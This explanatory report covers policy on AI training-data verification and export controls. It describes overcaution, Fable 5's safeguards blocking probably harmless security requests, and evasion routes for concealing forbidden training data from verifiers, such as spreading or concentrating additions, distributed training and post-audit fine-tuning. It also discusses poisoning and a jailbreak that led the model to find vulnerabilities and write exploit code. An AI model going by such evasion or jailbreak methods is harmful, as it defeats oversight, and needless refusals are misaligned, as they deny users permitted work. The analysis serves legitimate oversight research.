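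In 2023 David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory examined LAION-5B, a public list of links to more than five billion captioned web images. Developers had used it to train image generators such as Stable Diffusion. Thiel reported over 3,200 suspected images of child sexual abuse, and outside checks confirmed about 1,000 of them. LAION, the German non-profit behind the dataset, withdrew it and published a cleaned version in 2024.

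Five billion images were too many for anyone to look through, so Thiel used software to pick out likely candidates and compared their digital fingerprints with those of known abuse images. Each fingerprint is a short code computed from an image, and resizing or compressing the image barely changes the code. Child protection organisations keep lists of these codes, so software can recognise a known image without anyone viewing it again.

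A regulator looking for hazardous virology would have neither of Thiel's advantages, because frontier developers keep their data private and nobody maintains a list of fingerprints for dangerous science. An organisation can list an abuse image once for everybody because the image is illegal wherever it appears, but a paper on how a virus spreads is usually lawful and useful. The same finding may also appear in a review article, a lecture and a translation, each with a different fingerprint. A list of fingerprints for the most dangerous papers would be hazardous if it leaked, because anyone could compute the fingerprints of published papers and see which ones matched.

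Lawsuits have shown that outsiders can search private training data. In 2024 OpenAI agreed to let lawyers for a group of authors inspect its data on a computer without internet access. Lawyers for the *New York Times* and other newspapers spent more than 150 hours searching OpenAI's data for the newspapers' articles, then told the court that the company's engineers had accidentally erased much of the lawyers' work. In a suit by another group of authors, evidence showed that Anthropic had downloaded over seven million pirated books, and the company later agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle.

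These inspections protected trade secrets reasonably well, which weakens the objection that nobody can check training data without exposing it to competitors. But the newspapers knew which articles to look for and had a financial reason to pay for the search. They also depended on OpenAI to hand over the right files. A search can only find what is still on a company's computers, so a developer could train on a virology archive, delete it, and show inspectors everything else.

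### Testing the finished model

Membership inference means working out from a model's behaviour whether a particular item was in its training data. It works because models tend to predict text they were trained on slightly better than similar text they were not. *Membership Inference Attacks on Tokenizers of Large Language Models* (2025) credits the idea to Shokri and colleagues, who trained imitations of a target model with and without a given record and compared their outputs. A regulator could use membership inference to test whether a model was trained on a particular paper, even if the developer had deleted its copy.

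The signal is much weaker in large language models, because they train on huge collections and usually see each document only a few times. Duan and colleagues (2024), in *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?*, found that the tests barely beat guessing in most settings. Some apparent successes arose because the training documents were older than the comparison documents, so the test was partly detecting age. Hayes and colleagues (2025) tried a stronger method that requires training many comparison models. In practical settings, it ranked a random training document above a random document from outside the training data less than 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

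A test with a score just under 0.7 could flag 30% of the documents a model trained on and 10% of those it did not. If a regulator tested 10,000 virology papers and the developer had trained on 100 of them, the test would correctly flag about 30 papers and wrongly flag about 990. Only about 3% of the flagged papers would be real violations. No court should fine a company on that evidence, though it might help an inspector decide where to look.

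Tests of whether a model was trained on particular documents work better when they pool the weak signals from many documents, and recent tests increasingly target whole datasets. This makes them better suited to enforcing a rule about a named archive than a rule about a single paper. However, the regulator would need a comparable set of papers that the developer had certainly not used, which may be hard to find in a field whose literature is mostly online.

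### A record that the developer cannot rewrite

The most direct proposal is to make developers keep a record of training that is hard to fake. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) calls this "Proof-of-Training-Data". A developer gives a verifier evidence that particular data produced a particular set of weights, and the verifier tests that evidence. The method has five steps.

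1. Before training, the developer computes a hash of every document. A hash is a short code that changes completely if anyone alters even one character. The developer combines the hashes with a random number to produce a seed, which determines both the model's starting weights and the order of the documents.
2. During training, the developer regularly saves a copy of the weights, called a checkpoint.
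3. Afterwards, the verifier receives the data, code, settings and checkpoints, recomputes the seed, and confirms that the starting weights and the order match it.
4. The verifier uses a memorisation test to check whether each checkpoint reflects the documents that supposedly came just before it.
5. The verifier re-runs parts of the training, especially any that look suspicious.

The fixed order prevents a developer that trained on forbidden papers from hiding this by inventing an innocent dataset, with documents designed or arranged so that training on them appears to lead to the same weights. Changing one document reshuffles all of them. The developer doesn't know when a document will come up in training until it has fixed the whole collection, so it can't tailor the document to that moment.

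The memorisation test uses a pattern that Choi and colleagues found in language models. Just after training on a document, a model predicts it better than similar unseen text, and this advantage then fades. If the developer says it trained the model on a set of documents between the sixth and seventh checkpoints, the model's predictions of them should improve sharply at the seventh. Testing 1% of the documents is usually enough to see the pattern, which a made-up checkpoint won't show.

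To re-run a segment, the verifier loads one checkpoint, trains on the documents listed next, and compares the result with the following checkpoint. Tiny hardware differences prevent an exact match, so the verifier accepts results within a set tolerance. Re-running every segment would be the surest check, but a government would have to spend as much on computation as all the developers combined.

### Which cheats the method catches

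Choi and colleagues tested the method mainly on a version of GPT-2 with 124 million weights, which they trained on about 8.8 billion tokens and saved at 18 checkpoints. They tried four ways of cheating.

| Cheat | Evidence that exposes it |
|---|---|
| Joining the start of one training run to the end of another | The weights jump at the join, and the later model shows no memory of the earlier documents |
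| Inventing checkpoints in between to hide the jump | The memorisation pattern is missing |
| Claiming to have trained on documents that the developer skipped | The expected improvement is missing for some documents, even when the developer skipped only 5% |
| Training on extra, undeclared documents | The weights move unusually far, and a re-run ends in a different place |

For a ban on hazardous data, undeclared documents would matter most, and they are the hardest to catch. The memorisation test cannot help because the verifier doesn't know which documents to try. When the researchers added 5% undeclared computer code to one segment, the weights moved suspiciously far and a re-run confirmed the cheat. A smaller addition might not move the weights noticeably, and the verifier would then have to re-run the right segment by luck. If a developer tampered with one of 18 segments and the verifier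 re-ran two at random, the chance of choosing the right one would be one in nine.

Choi and colleagues acknowledge that their method would miss a modest addition to a few segments and can't detect backdoors. Souly and colleagues used 250 documents in their poisoning experiment, far too few for the method to notice. Even a useful virology library might be small enough to go undetected. O'Brien and colleagues used about 300 million tokens when they tried to restore missing biology to a filtered model. That would be 3.4% of the GPT-2 training data, but only 0.002% of a 15-trillion-token dataset like the one Meta used for Llama 3.

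The new tests use about 1.3% as much computation as the original training, which would cost the verifier $1.3 million for a $100 million model, plus the cost of any re-runs. The verifier also needs similar hardware and access to the developer's most valuable secrets, though Choi and colleagues suggest doing the work on an isolated computer system that both sides trust. The method does not cover reinforcement learning, which frontier developers now rely on heavily. In reinforcement learning, a model learns from its own attempts at a task, so nobody can list the data in advance.

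### Catching smaller additions

Later methods choose which steps to re-run unpredictably. *SciCheck* (2026) requires the trainer to register hashes of its checkpoints on a public ledger. The verifier then picks segments to re-run using a random number that did not exist at registration, such as the hash of the next block on a blockchain, so a cheating trainer cannot know which segments to do honestly. The re-runs are essential because a chain of hashes can show that nobody altered a record later, but not that the training it describes took place (*Auditability Is Not One Property*, 2026).

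*ReplayAudit* (2026) applies similar checks to companies that fine-tune models for clients. The company seals a record of its work, and an auditor re-runs randomly chosen steps. A rule on training data would depend on proofs that the training examples came from the declared dataset, but the tested version did not include them.

The most promising way to detect secret additions to the training data is a system called Witnesses, described in *Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026). It takes a compact fingerprint of the weights at every update and re-runs a random 1% of updates during training. It caught undeclared additions as well as omissions, and was nearly certain to catch amounts that earlier research suggests could poison a model. On a model with two billion weights, it increased training time by up to 19% and memory use by up to 11%. Nobody has shown that the overhead would stay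 this low for a frontier model. Even if it did, the extra computing time could add as much as $19 million to the cost of a $100 million training run.

The chance of catching a cheating developer depends on how it distributes the forbidden documents. If it put one in each of 250 updates, all of them would escape a check of 1% of updates with probability 0.99²⁵⁰, or about 8%. That would rise to 99% if it put all 250 in one update. Liu and Sharma spread their test additions evenly, so their results provide little evidence about catching documents concentrated in one update. Concentrating them may be less useful to the developer, though, because a model might learn less from a single update.

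Liu and Sharma also assume that the trainer cannot forge or modify the disguised program that signs the record, although it runs on the trainer's own computers. That may be reasonable for their main purpose, helping scientists trust one another's published results. But a company with billions of dollars at stake would have far more reason and skill to break the program than a graduate student would.

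### Proof without disclosure

Zero-knowledge proofs could remove the need to trust either the trainer's software or an inspector's discretion. Such a proof convinces anyone that a computation followed stated rules without revealing its private inputs. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) describes how a trainer could commit to a dataset in advance, prove that each batch of examples came from it, and combine the proofs for all the steps into one. This method could address xAI's complaint that disclosure destroys trade secrets.

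Checking a proof takes seconds at most, but producing one takes much longer. Xia, Xu and Wang (2026), in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*, report that proving one step of a low-compute form of fine-tuning takes two to four minutes for models with 3 to 13 billion weights, about 1,000 times longer than the step itself. At that speed, proving 10,000 steps would take two to four weeks. Xia and colleagues expect specialised hardware to help, although few existing designs for it have been tried on AI models.

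Liang, Guo and colleagues (2026) say in *zkLLMPoT* that proving the whole training of a large language model takes too much computation to be practical. In their method, the developer instead commits to the finished model's weights, an auditor then chooses some text, and the developer proves how well those exact weights predict it. For a model with 13 billion weights, proving the main operations took 131 seconds.

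An auditor could use this method to test whether a model was trained on a suspected virology paper, without seeing the weights. The developer could not substitute a cleaner model, but the result would still be subject to the errors of any membership test. The auditor might learn more by asking difficult biology questions that the developer had not seen, although this would measure only what the model knows, not how it learned it.

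### Watching the chips

Even a perfect record of one training run can't show whether the developer did forbidden training elsewhere. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, therefore divide verification into checking the uses of computation that a developer declares and making sure there are no others. They propose six layers of verification, designed mainly for governments that don't trust each other and for projects that use thousands of AI chips for months.

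| Layer | How it would work | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | Chips log traces of their activity for confidential analysis | Serious technical problems remain, and some existing chips may need replacing |
| Network taps | Devices compare the data passing between chips with the declared work | The strongest versions need new hardware around the chips |
| Analogue sensors | Power meters and similar devices check that the declared work accounts for all the computation | Inspectors probably need separate trusted computers to analyse the results |
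| Whistleblower programmes | Staff report violations through protected channels | They depend on how many people know and how loyal they are |
| Interviews | Inspectors question staff and look for inconsistencies | Staff may lie successfully |
| National intelligence | Agencies use informants, intercepted communications and hacking | Other parties cannot easily check the findings |

Baker and colleagues think developers could probably circumvent the three technical layers until much more research is done. Whistleblowing and interviews could start soon, and a state could introduce them with an ordinary law. California would need to extend SB 53's whistleblower protections to the engineers who load the training data.

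Chip monitoring and sampling are better at enforcing rules that allow some unapproved data than rules that allow none. Suppose a statute required 90% of a model's training data to come from approved sources. If more than 10% were unapproved, a random sample of 50 documents from a reliable record would miss the unapproved data less than 1% of the time. The computation used to train on that much data would also exceed the margin of error of a power meter accurate to within 5%. If the statute required 100%, a single unapproved document would be a violation. Inspectors would have to check every document to rule one out, and the computation used to train on it could easily fall within the meter's margin of error.

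Better chips could narrow that margin. *Part III* of a series on flexible hardware-enabled guarantees (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) discusses a proposed processor that would sit inside a tamper-resistant enclosure with an AI chip and produce verifiable claims about what the chip had done. For rival countries to trust it, they would have to agree on the design, watch the factories and test samples of the finished devices.

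Aarne and Petrie suggest examining about one device in 1,000 closely. If someone slipped 1,000 compromised devices into production, inspectors would have a 63% chance of examining at least one. With ten compromised devices, the chance would be only 1%, and a few devices could be enough for prohibited fine-tuning. Governments would also have to register or otherwise manage the powerful chips companies already own that lack such processors.

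### Training in many small places

Any system for tracking chips has to find them first. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, consider this the part of enforcement most likely to fail as dangerous models require less computation. New chips are relatively easy to track because one company, TSMC, makes almost all the advanced processors and only three firms make the memory they need. Existing chips are harder to track. Satellites reliably find data centres using more than about 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips, but may miss smaller ones.

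A developer might therefore split its hardware among many small sites. Each site trains its own copy of the model for a while, and the sites then exchange and average their changes over the internet. Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, simulated a developer with at most the equivalent of 16 H100s at each site and a 100 megabit-per-second connection, similar to home broadband. The hardware needed to exceed 10²⁵ FLOP, the European Union's threshold, within two years would cost about $31 million.

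Distributed training that exceeds California's threshold of 10²⁶ operations would cost $3.8 billion and require more than 4,700 sites. The resulting model would be about as good as one trained in a conventional data centre with a fifth of the computation. No sensible company would do this just to avoid SB 53's paperwork, but an outright ban on training certain models would provide a stronger motive.

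Rahman works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. The simulation extends published experiments to much larger scales, but developers have already trained a model with 72 billion weights this way. Rahman recommends tracking chips and money, protecting whistleblowers, and basing the registration of clusters partly on their memory, which limits the size of the model that a small site can train.

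A developer may not need to hide a frontier-scale run to train a model on hazardous data. Maiwald and colleagues spent about $80 on computing time to restore viral knowledge to their largest protein model. A developer could let inspectors watch its entire main training run, then train the model on forbidden data using a single rented machine. Satellites and power meters would not detect this additional training.

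### What a statute would have to require

Searches, staff interviews and whistleblowing are available now, and membership tests can provide leads. Methods for recording and re-running training exist as research software, which Liu and Sharma have tested on models of up to two billion weights. Full zero-knowledge proofs of frontier training and chips that can produce trustworthy records of their own activity are still proposals. No regulator appears to require any of the technical methods for training data, although Chinese providers should keep records of data collection and the European Commission can request access to a general-purpose model.

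Voluntary records would be of limited use because a dishonest developer could decline to keep them. A statute would have to make developers send the regulator a hash of their dataset before training; the hash would reveal nothing about the contents. It would also have to make them keep the data, code and checkpoints and, once they had committed to the record, let inspectors choose which segments of training to re-run. Reinforcement learning produces data during training, so developers could not commit to that data beforehand and would need to save it as it arose.

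The statute should apply to every stage of training up to release. If the published weights had to match the last weights on record, inspectors could detect an undeclared round of fine-tuning, because it would change the weights. This would not catch a model that the developer kept secret. The law would also have to punish missing or unreproducible records as severely as hidden data, or a guilty company could get a lighter penalty by discarding its checkpoints.

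Proving that a model was trained on the declared data would not show that the data was safe. Inspectors would still have to search it for prohibited material. A ban on substantial use of particular named archives would be much easier to enforce than a ban on every hazardous document, because inspectors would know what to look for.

The computation for random checks need not be expensive. Re-running 1% of a $100 million training run would cost about $1 million, so a government could check ten developers once each for $10 million, plus the salaries of qualified staff.

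## Export controls on hacking tools and on Anthropic's models

Regulators would not need to know what data a model was trained on if the law controlled who may use it. Export controls work this way, and the United States has applied them to hacking in two different forms. In 2013 it agreed with other countries to license certain hacking tools, but it took eight years to produce a rule that didn't also obstruct the people who fix software. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department told Anthropic that no foreign national could use its two newest models without a licence, and within hours Anthropic had switched both models off for everyone.

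### The 2013 control on "intrusion software"

The Wassenaar Arrangement is a group of countries that decide by consensus which weapons and dual-use goods to place under export controls. Each member then writes the shared list into its own law. In December 2013 the group, then 41 countries, added tools connected with "intrusion software" to the list. According to Privacy International's *US Publishes Proposed Rules Implementing 2013 Wassenaar Agreements* (2015), the members meant to cover targeted surveillance tools, commonly called spyware or "state trojans".

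The agreed definition covers software designed or modified to avoid detection by a computer's monitoring tools or to defeat its protections. The software must also either extract or alter data, or change a program's normal execution so that it follows outside instructions. The definition excludes debuggers and some other ordinary programming tools.

This definition depends on what software does, regardless of its purpose. It covers spyware on a journalist's phone, and it can also cover an exploit (code that takes advantage of a flaw) that a researcher writes only to convince a manufacturer that the flaw is real. The members therefore left intrusion software itself off the list. Instead, they controlled products that generate, operate, deliver or communicate with it, and the technology (in effect, the know-how) for developing it. A spyware company would need a licence to export the system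 that plants its spyware on phones, but researchers could still exchange samples of malicious code.

The control on know-how caused most of the problems, because an explanation that would teach a stranger to write an exploit is often the same one a manufacturer needs to fix the flaw.

### Why the first American draft alarmed researchers

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) runs American controls on dual-use exports. Its draft rule of May 2015, *Wassenaar Arrangement 2013 Plenary Agreements Implementation*, would have required a licence to export the products and technology it covered to any country except Canada, with almost no exceptions. BIS wrote that the products included penetration-testing software, which companies use to attack their own networks to find weaknesses. The technology included "proprietary research on the vulnerabilities and exploitation of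 computers". BIS could have asked applicants for source code, and would normally have refused a licence for any product with "zero-day" capability, meaning the ability to exploit flaws that the manufacturer doesn't yet know about.

Suppose a researcher in Texas finds a flaw in a German company's software. She writes an exploit to prove it and wants to explain her technique so that the company can fix the flaw. Under the draft, she could send the exploit, but the explanation might count as technology for developing intrusion software, and she might have to wait for a licence before giving it. She might need another licence to discuss the technique with an Indian colleague in her own office, because American law treats the release of controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States as an export to that person's home country, known as a deemed export.

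BIS promised favourable reviews for exports to American companies' subsidiaries in most countries and to commercial partners in some allied ones. It also expected to issue broad licences. But even a favourable review takes time, and while defenders wait for permission to share details of a flaw, an intruder who has found the same flaw can exploit it.

BIS admitted that it did not know what effect the draft rule would have, and asked the public whether it would harm legitimate research. Many people answered that it would. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's note *Pardon the Intrusion* (2015) describes alarm among security experts that the vague definition would stifle international research. Lawfare's *Wassenaar Export Controls on Surveillance Tools* recounts complaints from the security companies Symantec and FireEye that the draft rule covered some of their defensive products, because these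 also hook into a system and modify its code. The control on technology would also have covered demonstration exploits and automated vulnerability generators. Commerce withdrew the draft.

### From the tool to the recipient

The US government took the problem back to the Wassenaar group, and BSA (2017), a software trade association, applauded the move. In December 2017 the members exempted "vulnerability disclosure" and "cyber incident response" from the control on technology (The Register, *Infosec controls relaxed a little after latest Wassenaar meeting*, 2017). Katie Moussouris, a security specialist who took part in the negotiations, wrote in The Hill that the negotiators wanted to prevent unintended consequences, especially disruption to internet defences.

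Vulnerability disclosure means reporting a flaw to the people responsible for fixing it, or analysing it with them, to get it fixed. Incident response means exchanging necessary information about an attack with the people responsible for dealing with it. The researcher in Texas could now explain her technique to the German company without a licence. She might still need one to teach it privately to a researcher in China who had no part in repairing the program.

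The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) published a new rule in October 2021, which took effect on 7 March 2022 after a delay (Mohawk Global, *Interim Rule for New Cybersecurity Export Controls Delayed to March*, 2022). The law firm alert *Commerce Department Issues Long-Awaited Rule on Cybersecurity, Hacking Tools* (2021) describes the rule's purpose as curtailing exports of hacking tools to China, Russia and other countries that might use them maliciously. The rule added an exception called Authorized Cybersecurity Exports, which lets companies send controlled tools to many recipients without a licence. BIS's *EAR ‘cyber rule’ FAQs* (2022) explains who qualifies.

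| Recipient of a controlled hacking tool | Does the exporter need a licence? |
|---|---|
| A bank, insurer, civil medical institution or subsidiary of an American company, outside embargoed countries | No |
| Another private recipient in most countries | No |
| Another private recipient in a country on certain lists of concern, which include China and Russia | Only if the purpose is something other than disclosing a flaw or responding to an incident |
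| A government body in a country on a wider set of lists | Generally yes, even to disclose a flaw |
| Anyone in an embargoed country | Yes |

The exception never applies if the exporter knows, or has reason to know, that someone will use the tool on a system without its owner's authorisation.

An American company can therefore send a testing tool to a private hospital in Shanghai without a licence, but it needs one to send the same tool to a Chinese ministry. BIS gives the example of an American expert who trains the security staff of a partner company in a listed country. The exception covers the training if only those staff attend, but the expert needs a licence if the company also invites a few officials from its government.

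The rule avoids much of the dual-use dilemma by treating users differently. The exporter can ask whether the customer is the hospital or the ministry, which no test of the software could show. This suits commercial sales, where a company usually knows its buyers. The rule doesn't restrict a hacking tool that its author has posted for anyone to download, because export law doesn't cover publicly available software. It also doesn't control exploits themselves.

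BIS also told a penetration tester that running testing software from a server in the United States for a client abroad is not an export. That answer mattered four years later, when Commerce tried to control a model that ran only on company servers.

### The order of 12 June 2026

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which use the same underlying model, on 9 June 2026. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to the public, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to a few vetted partners for defensive work. A week earlier, President Trump had signed an executive order creating a voluntary process for developers to show the government new models before release. HSF Kramer's *License to model* (2026) reports that Anthropic had given officials a preview of the model and worked with them to reduce its risks.

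On the evening of Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick requiring it to obtain a licence before giving either model to any foreign national, anywhere in the world. Lutnick threatened civil and criminal penalties if the company did not comply, according to Bloomberg's *Lutnick’s Letter to Anthropic Warned of Curbs on Top AI Models*, which draws on a copy of the letter.

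The letter was an "is informed" notice, which BIS can use to tell a single company, privately and with immediate effect, that it needs a licence for a particular export. BIS had previously used such notices to stop sales of advanced chips to China. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, calls the letter the first use of export controls to limit access to an AI model.

The order let US citizens and lawful permanent residents keep using both models, but Anthropic could not tell which users they were. An internet address may show that a user is in Chicago, but not whether she is a citizen or a student on a visa, whom the order barred. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) describes the model as having hundreds of millions of customers, and the order allowed no time to check their citizenship or immigration status, so Anthropic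 cut off everyone. The order even covered Anthropic's own foreign employees, and Rozenshtein pointed out that barring them might exclude some of the researchers needed to fix whatever had worried the government.

### What prompted the order

The government did not explain its concern in the letter. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), published on 30 June, confirms that the order followed a report by Amazon researchers. They had found a way of prompting Fable 5 that bypassed its safeguards and got it to identify several software vulnerabilities. In one case, the model also wrote code showing how to exploit the vulnerability.

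David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, gave the government's side. According to Rozenshtein's summary, Sacks said that a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government had shown officials the jailbreak, that the officials asked Anthropic to fix it or withdraw the model, and that Anthropic refused. Sacks said the jailbreak allowed the "operability of a cyber weapon" and described the export control as a last resort.

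In July, Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress that the order rested on "our evaluation of the risks of the dissemination of the model" (S&P Global, 2026). When pressed on who had made that evaluation, he said that the work belonged to another part of Commerce and named the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). But Anthropic says CAISI's researchers tested its safeguards from both before and after the order and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". The order may have rested on an assessment that remains secret, but the only expert judgment from CAISI that either side has described publicly is the favourable one that Anthropic reports.

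Some details that circulated widely have weaker support than others.

| Claim | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Commerce required a licence for every foreign national | Lutnick's letter, which Bloomberg obtained |
| Amazon researchers got past Fable 5's safeguards | Anthropic's confirmation on 30 June |
| Anthropic refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model | Sacks's public account; neither of Anthropic's two statements mentions such a request |
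| Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, raised the matter with the White House | A *Wall Street Journal* report, which Kessler would neither confirm nor deny |
| The White House gave Anthropic 90 minutes to comply | Press reports, which Fortune (2026) summarised |

Political hostility may also have influenced the order. The Pentagon had already cut ties with Anthropic, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the order. Rozenshtein notes that the government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with comparable abilities. These facts don't prove that officials acted out of spite, but that is hard to rule out because the letter stated no criteria.

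### Whether other models could do the same

Anthropic mainly argued that the bypass gave attackers nothing new. It tested other models on the tasks in Amazon's report and found that several, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tested, even its own older Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration of the exploit. Anthropic also said that the flaws were minor and already known.

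If this is right, the order did very little to hinder attackers, who could use another model. But the test used simple, known flaws, which can't reveal much difference between a weak model and a strong one. The government could reasonably worry that the same technique would let Fable 5 find serious flaws that Haiku could not. Anthropic says that the technique exposed none of the abilities that set Mythos 5 apart, and that thousands of hours of testing before release had produced no universal jailbreak, meaning one that unlocks a wide range of harmful behaviour. An independent test on harder targets would have been better evidence than either side's assertions.

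The government's theory also does not easily explain why it restricted Mythos 5. The bypass concerned Fable 5's safeguards, and only organisations that Anthropic had vetted could use Mythos 5. Officials may have thought that a foreign employee at one of those organisations would not need a jailbreak. Still, the order took the stronger tool away from people whom Anthropic had chosen because they defended computer systems.

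### The security researchers' letter

On 14 June Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, and other specialists published an open letter to Lutnick and the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross. SC Media's *100-plus cyber leaders, experts urge feds not to block Fable access* gives its title as "On Transparent AI Cyber Protections". The cryptographer Bruce Schneier and a former AI officer at the National Security Agency signed it, as did Moussouris, who had helped negotiate the Wassenaar exemptions. The signatories wrote that the order had "taken the best models away from defenders". By 16 June nearly 150 people had signed, according to Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026).

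Stamos also told Axios that the government had set a precedent "that American models can't do defensive security research". A company that fears losing its product over a jailbreak has a strong reason to make its model refuse anything that resembles hacking, including requests from people trying to fix software.

AI Village, a group that has run public events to test model safeguards, helped to draft the letter. Its separate statement, *On Fable and Export Controls* (2026), agrees with Lutnick that determined attackers can get past safeguards, but argues that this is true of all language models, so a standard of perfect resistance would be impossible to apply consistently. It also says that attackers are exploiting newly reported flaws faster than before, that many independent programmers rely on AI to keep up, and that many of those programmers are not American.

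The letter's argument is stronger for Mythos 5 than for Fable 5. Anthropic had set Fable 5's safeguards to block many cybersecurity requests, including some it knew were probably harmless, so the model was already less useful to defenders before the government intervened. They could still use it for ordinary programming, including fixing flaws that had already been found. They could also turn to other models. If those were as capable at routine security work as Anthropic claimed, defenders, like attackers, lost less than the letter suggests.

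### Is using a hosted model an export?

Commerce could require a licence only for an export, a re-export or a transfer within a foreign country. Anthropic did not send the model to anyone. When someone in Canada used Fable 5, they typed a question and a computer run by Anthropic or a cloud company sent back an answer. Rozenshtein distinguishes three things the government might call the export: the model's weights, its answers, or access to the running model.

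The weights fit the law best, since whoever has them has the technology, but customers never received them. A control on weights would have reached only those foreign employees of Anthropic who could get at them. (Publishing weights for download raises separate problems for export law.)

The order instead treated access as the export. *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, a Harvard Law Review blog essay and the most detailed analysis of this idea, argues that it is a considerable stretch. For users inside the United States, the government has to rely on the deemed-export rule, which requires a "release" of technology or source code. BIS explained in 2016 that a release has to reveal the technology, so a brief look or the mere possibility of access may not be enough. Someone who uses Fable 5 never sees its weights, design or code.

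According to the essay, Commerce would probably reply that access can reveal the technology gradually, through distillation. Anthropic has complained that Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, extracted abilities from its models by asking them huge numbers of questions. The essay's rebuttal is a comparison with ordinary software. Programmers write source code, which people can read, and then convert it into object code, which a computer runs. The deemed-export rule covers only source code, although a skilled person can laboriously work back to it from object code. Since that possibility doesn't make sharing object code a release, the essay argues, a conversation with a model shouldn't count as a release just because distillation is possible.

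The comparison would be weaker if distillation were much cheaper than reverse engineering. But distillation requires many queries, so this concern would be a stronger reason to limit mass querying than to stop a Canadian from asking for help with a spreadsheet.

BIS's past guidance also counts against the order. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) cites three advisory opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, in which BIS consistently said that remote use of software is not an export if the user receives no technology or source code. BIS's answer to the penetration tester is less direct support, because there an American ran the software on the foreign client's behalf. In January 2026 the House passed a Remote Access Security Act, which would give BIS power over remote use. A more natural reading of that vote is that the House thought BIS lacked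 this power, though supporters of the order could say that legislators sometimes confirm a power an agency already has.

Rozenshtein suggests that a model's answers might themselves be exports. Export law defines technology as information necessary to develop, produce or use a controlled item, and instructions for building a hacking tool could qualify. This avoids the problem of release, because the user plainly receives the answer. But under the 2021 rule, BIS does not control exploits or information about the discovery of a flaw, and it exempts know-how for developing exploits when it goes to the people who will repair the program. A person who had written the list of flaws and the demonstration in Amazon's report would not have needed a licence under that rule to send them to the affected manufacturers in Germany or Japan.

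Even if access counts as an export, the government still has to justify a worldwide ban. One of the two provisions Lutnick cited concerns uses by military intelligence services in particular countries, such as China and Russia. Mayer Brown thinks the models' reported abilities gave BIS some factual basis for worrying about such uses, but knows of no precedent for applying the provision to every foreign person regardless of country or purpose. The other provision allows interim controls on emerging technology that is essential to national security. Four members of Congress, two from each party, asked Lutnick whether he had followed that provision's consultation process (the Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026)). Kessler later testified that the order had no interagency review and did not need one.

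The best argument for the government rests on the law's purpose. In *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*, the export lawyer Loveless (2026) points out that export controls have always covered intangible technology and software, and that a frontier model is the kind of dual-use capability they exist to govern. That explains why a government would want this power, but it doesn't show that Congress has granted it.

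Anthropic might also have argued that the law exempts widely available software. This argument is plausible, according to the Harvard essay, but it is hard to reconcile with the main objection. If using Fable 5 reveals nothing about the technology, then giving the public access to it can hardly have published the technology. A company can argue both points in the alternative, though a judge would probably notice the tension.

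The one lawsuit that directly raised these questions ended before a judge could rule on them. Legion LegalTech, an American company with employees in Canada, had built its platform on Fable 5 and sued on 23 June. MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026) reports its claim that the order went beyond what the Export Control Reform Act, the statute behind the regulations, allows. Legion dropped the case after access returned, according to *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026), published by Spencer Fane, the firm that represented it. Commerce withdrew the order without giving up the legal theory behind it, so it could send a similar letter to another developer.

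### How access returned

The Commerce Department first eased the controls on 26 June, and only for Mythos 5. Lutnick wrote that Anthropic no longer needed a licence to give the model to organisations named in an annex, to those organisations' foreign employees or to its own foreign employees. Anthropic described the approved group as American organisations that operate and defend critical infrastructure. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) quotes Lutnick's letter, in which he also reserved the right to change the list "at any time".

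On 30 June a third letter removed the licence requirement for both models, according to Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). Fable 5 became available again worldwide on 1 July. Mythos 5 remained limited to approved partners, as it had been from the start.

Anthropic had trained a new classifier to recognise requests that use the technique in Amazon's report, and says it blocks the technique in over 99% of cases. The classifier also stops more of the harmless requests that come up in routine coding and debugging, and Anthropic passes these to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. A programmer may therefore get a weaker answer about an ordinary bug that looks like a security flaw.

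Anthropic also promised to give the government earlier access to future models and their safeguards, tell it quickly about significant jailbreaks, and assign staff and computing power to joint research. With Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others, it is drafting a scale for the severity of jailbreaks. Severity would depend on how much a jailbreak adds to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much work it takes to use, and how easily someone could find it. By Anthropic's account, Amazon's technique would score low on at least the first of these.

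### Enforcing the two controls

A company that sells hacking tools can usually work out before a sale whether it needs a licence under the 2021 rule, though BIS had to publish 34 questions and answers to explain how. The 2026 order was clear to Anthropic because it named the company's models, but other developers could not tell whether they would be next. Lutnick did not specify what level of ability or type of jailbreak would trigger a control. Mayer Brown suggests that BIS could publish technical criteria in its holding category for newly controlled items. The severity scale might supply some of these criteria, but developers would then have a large part in writing the standard the government uses to judge them.

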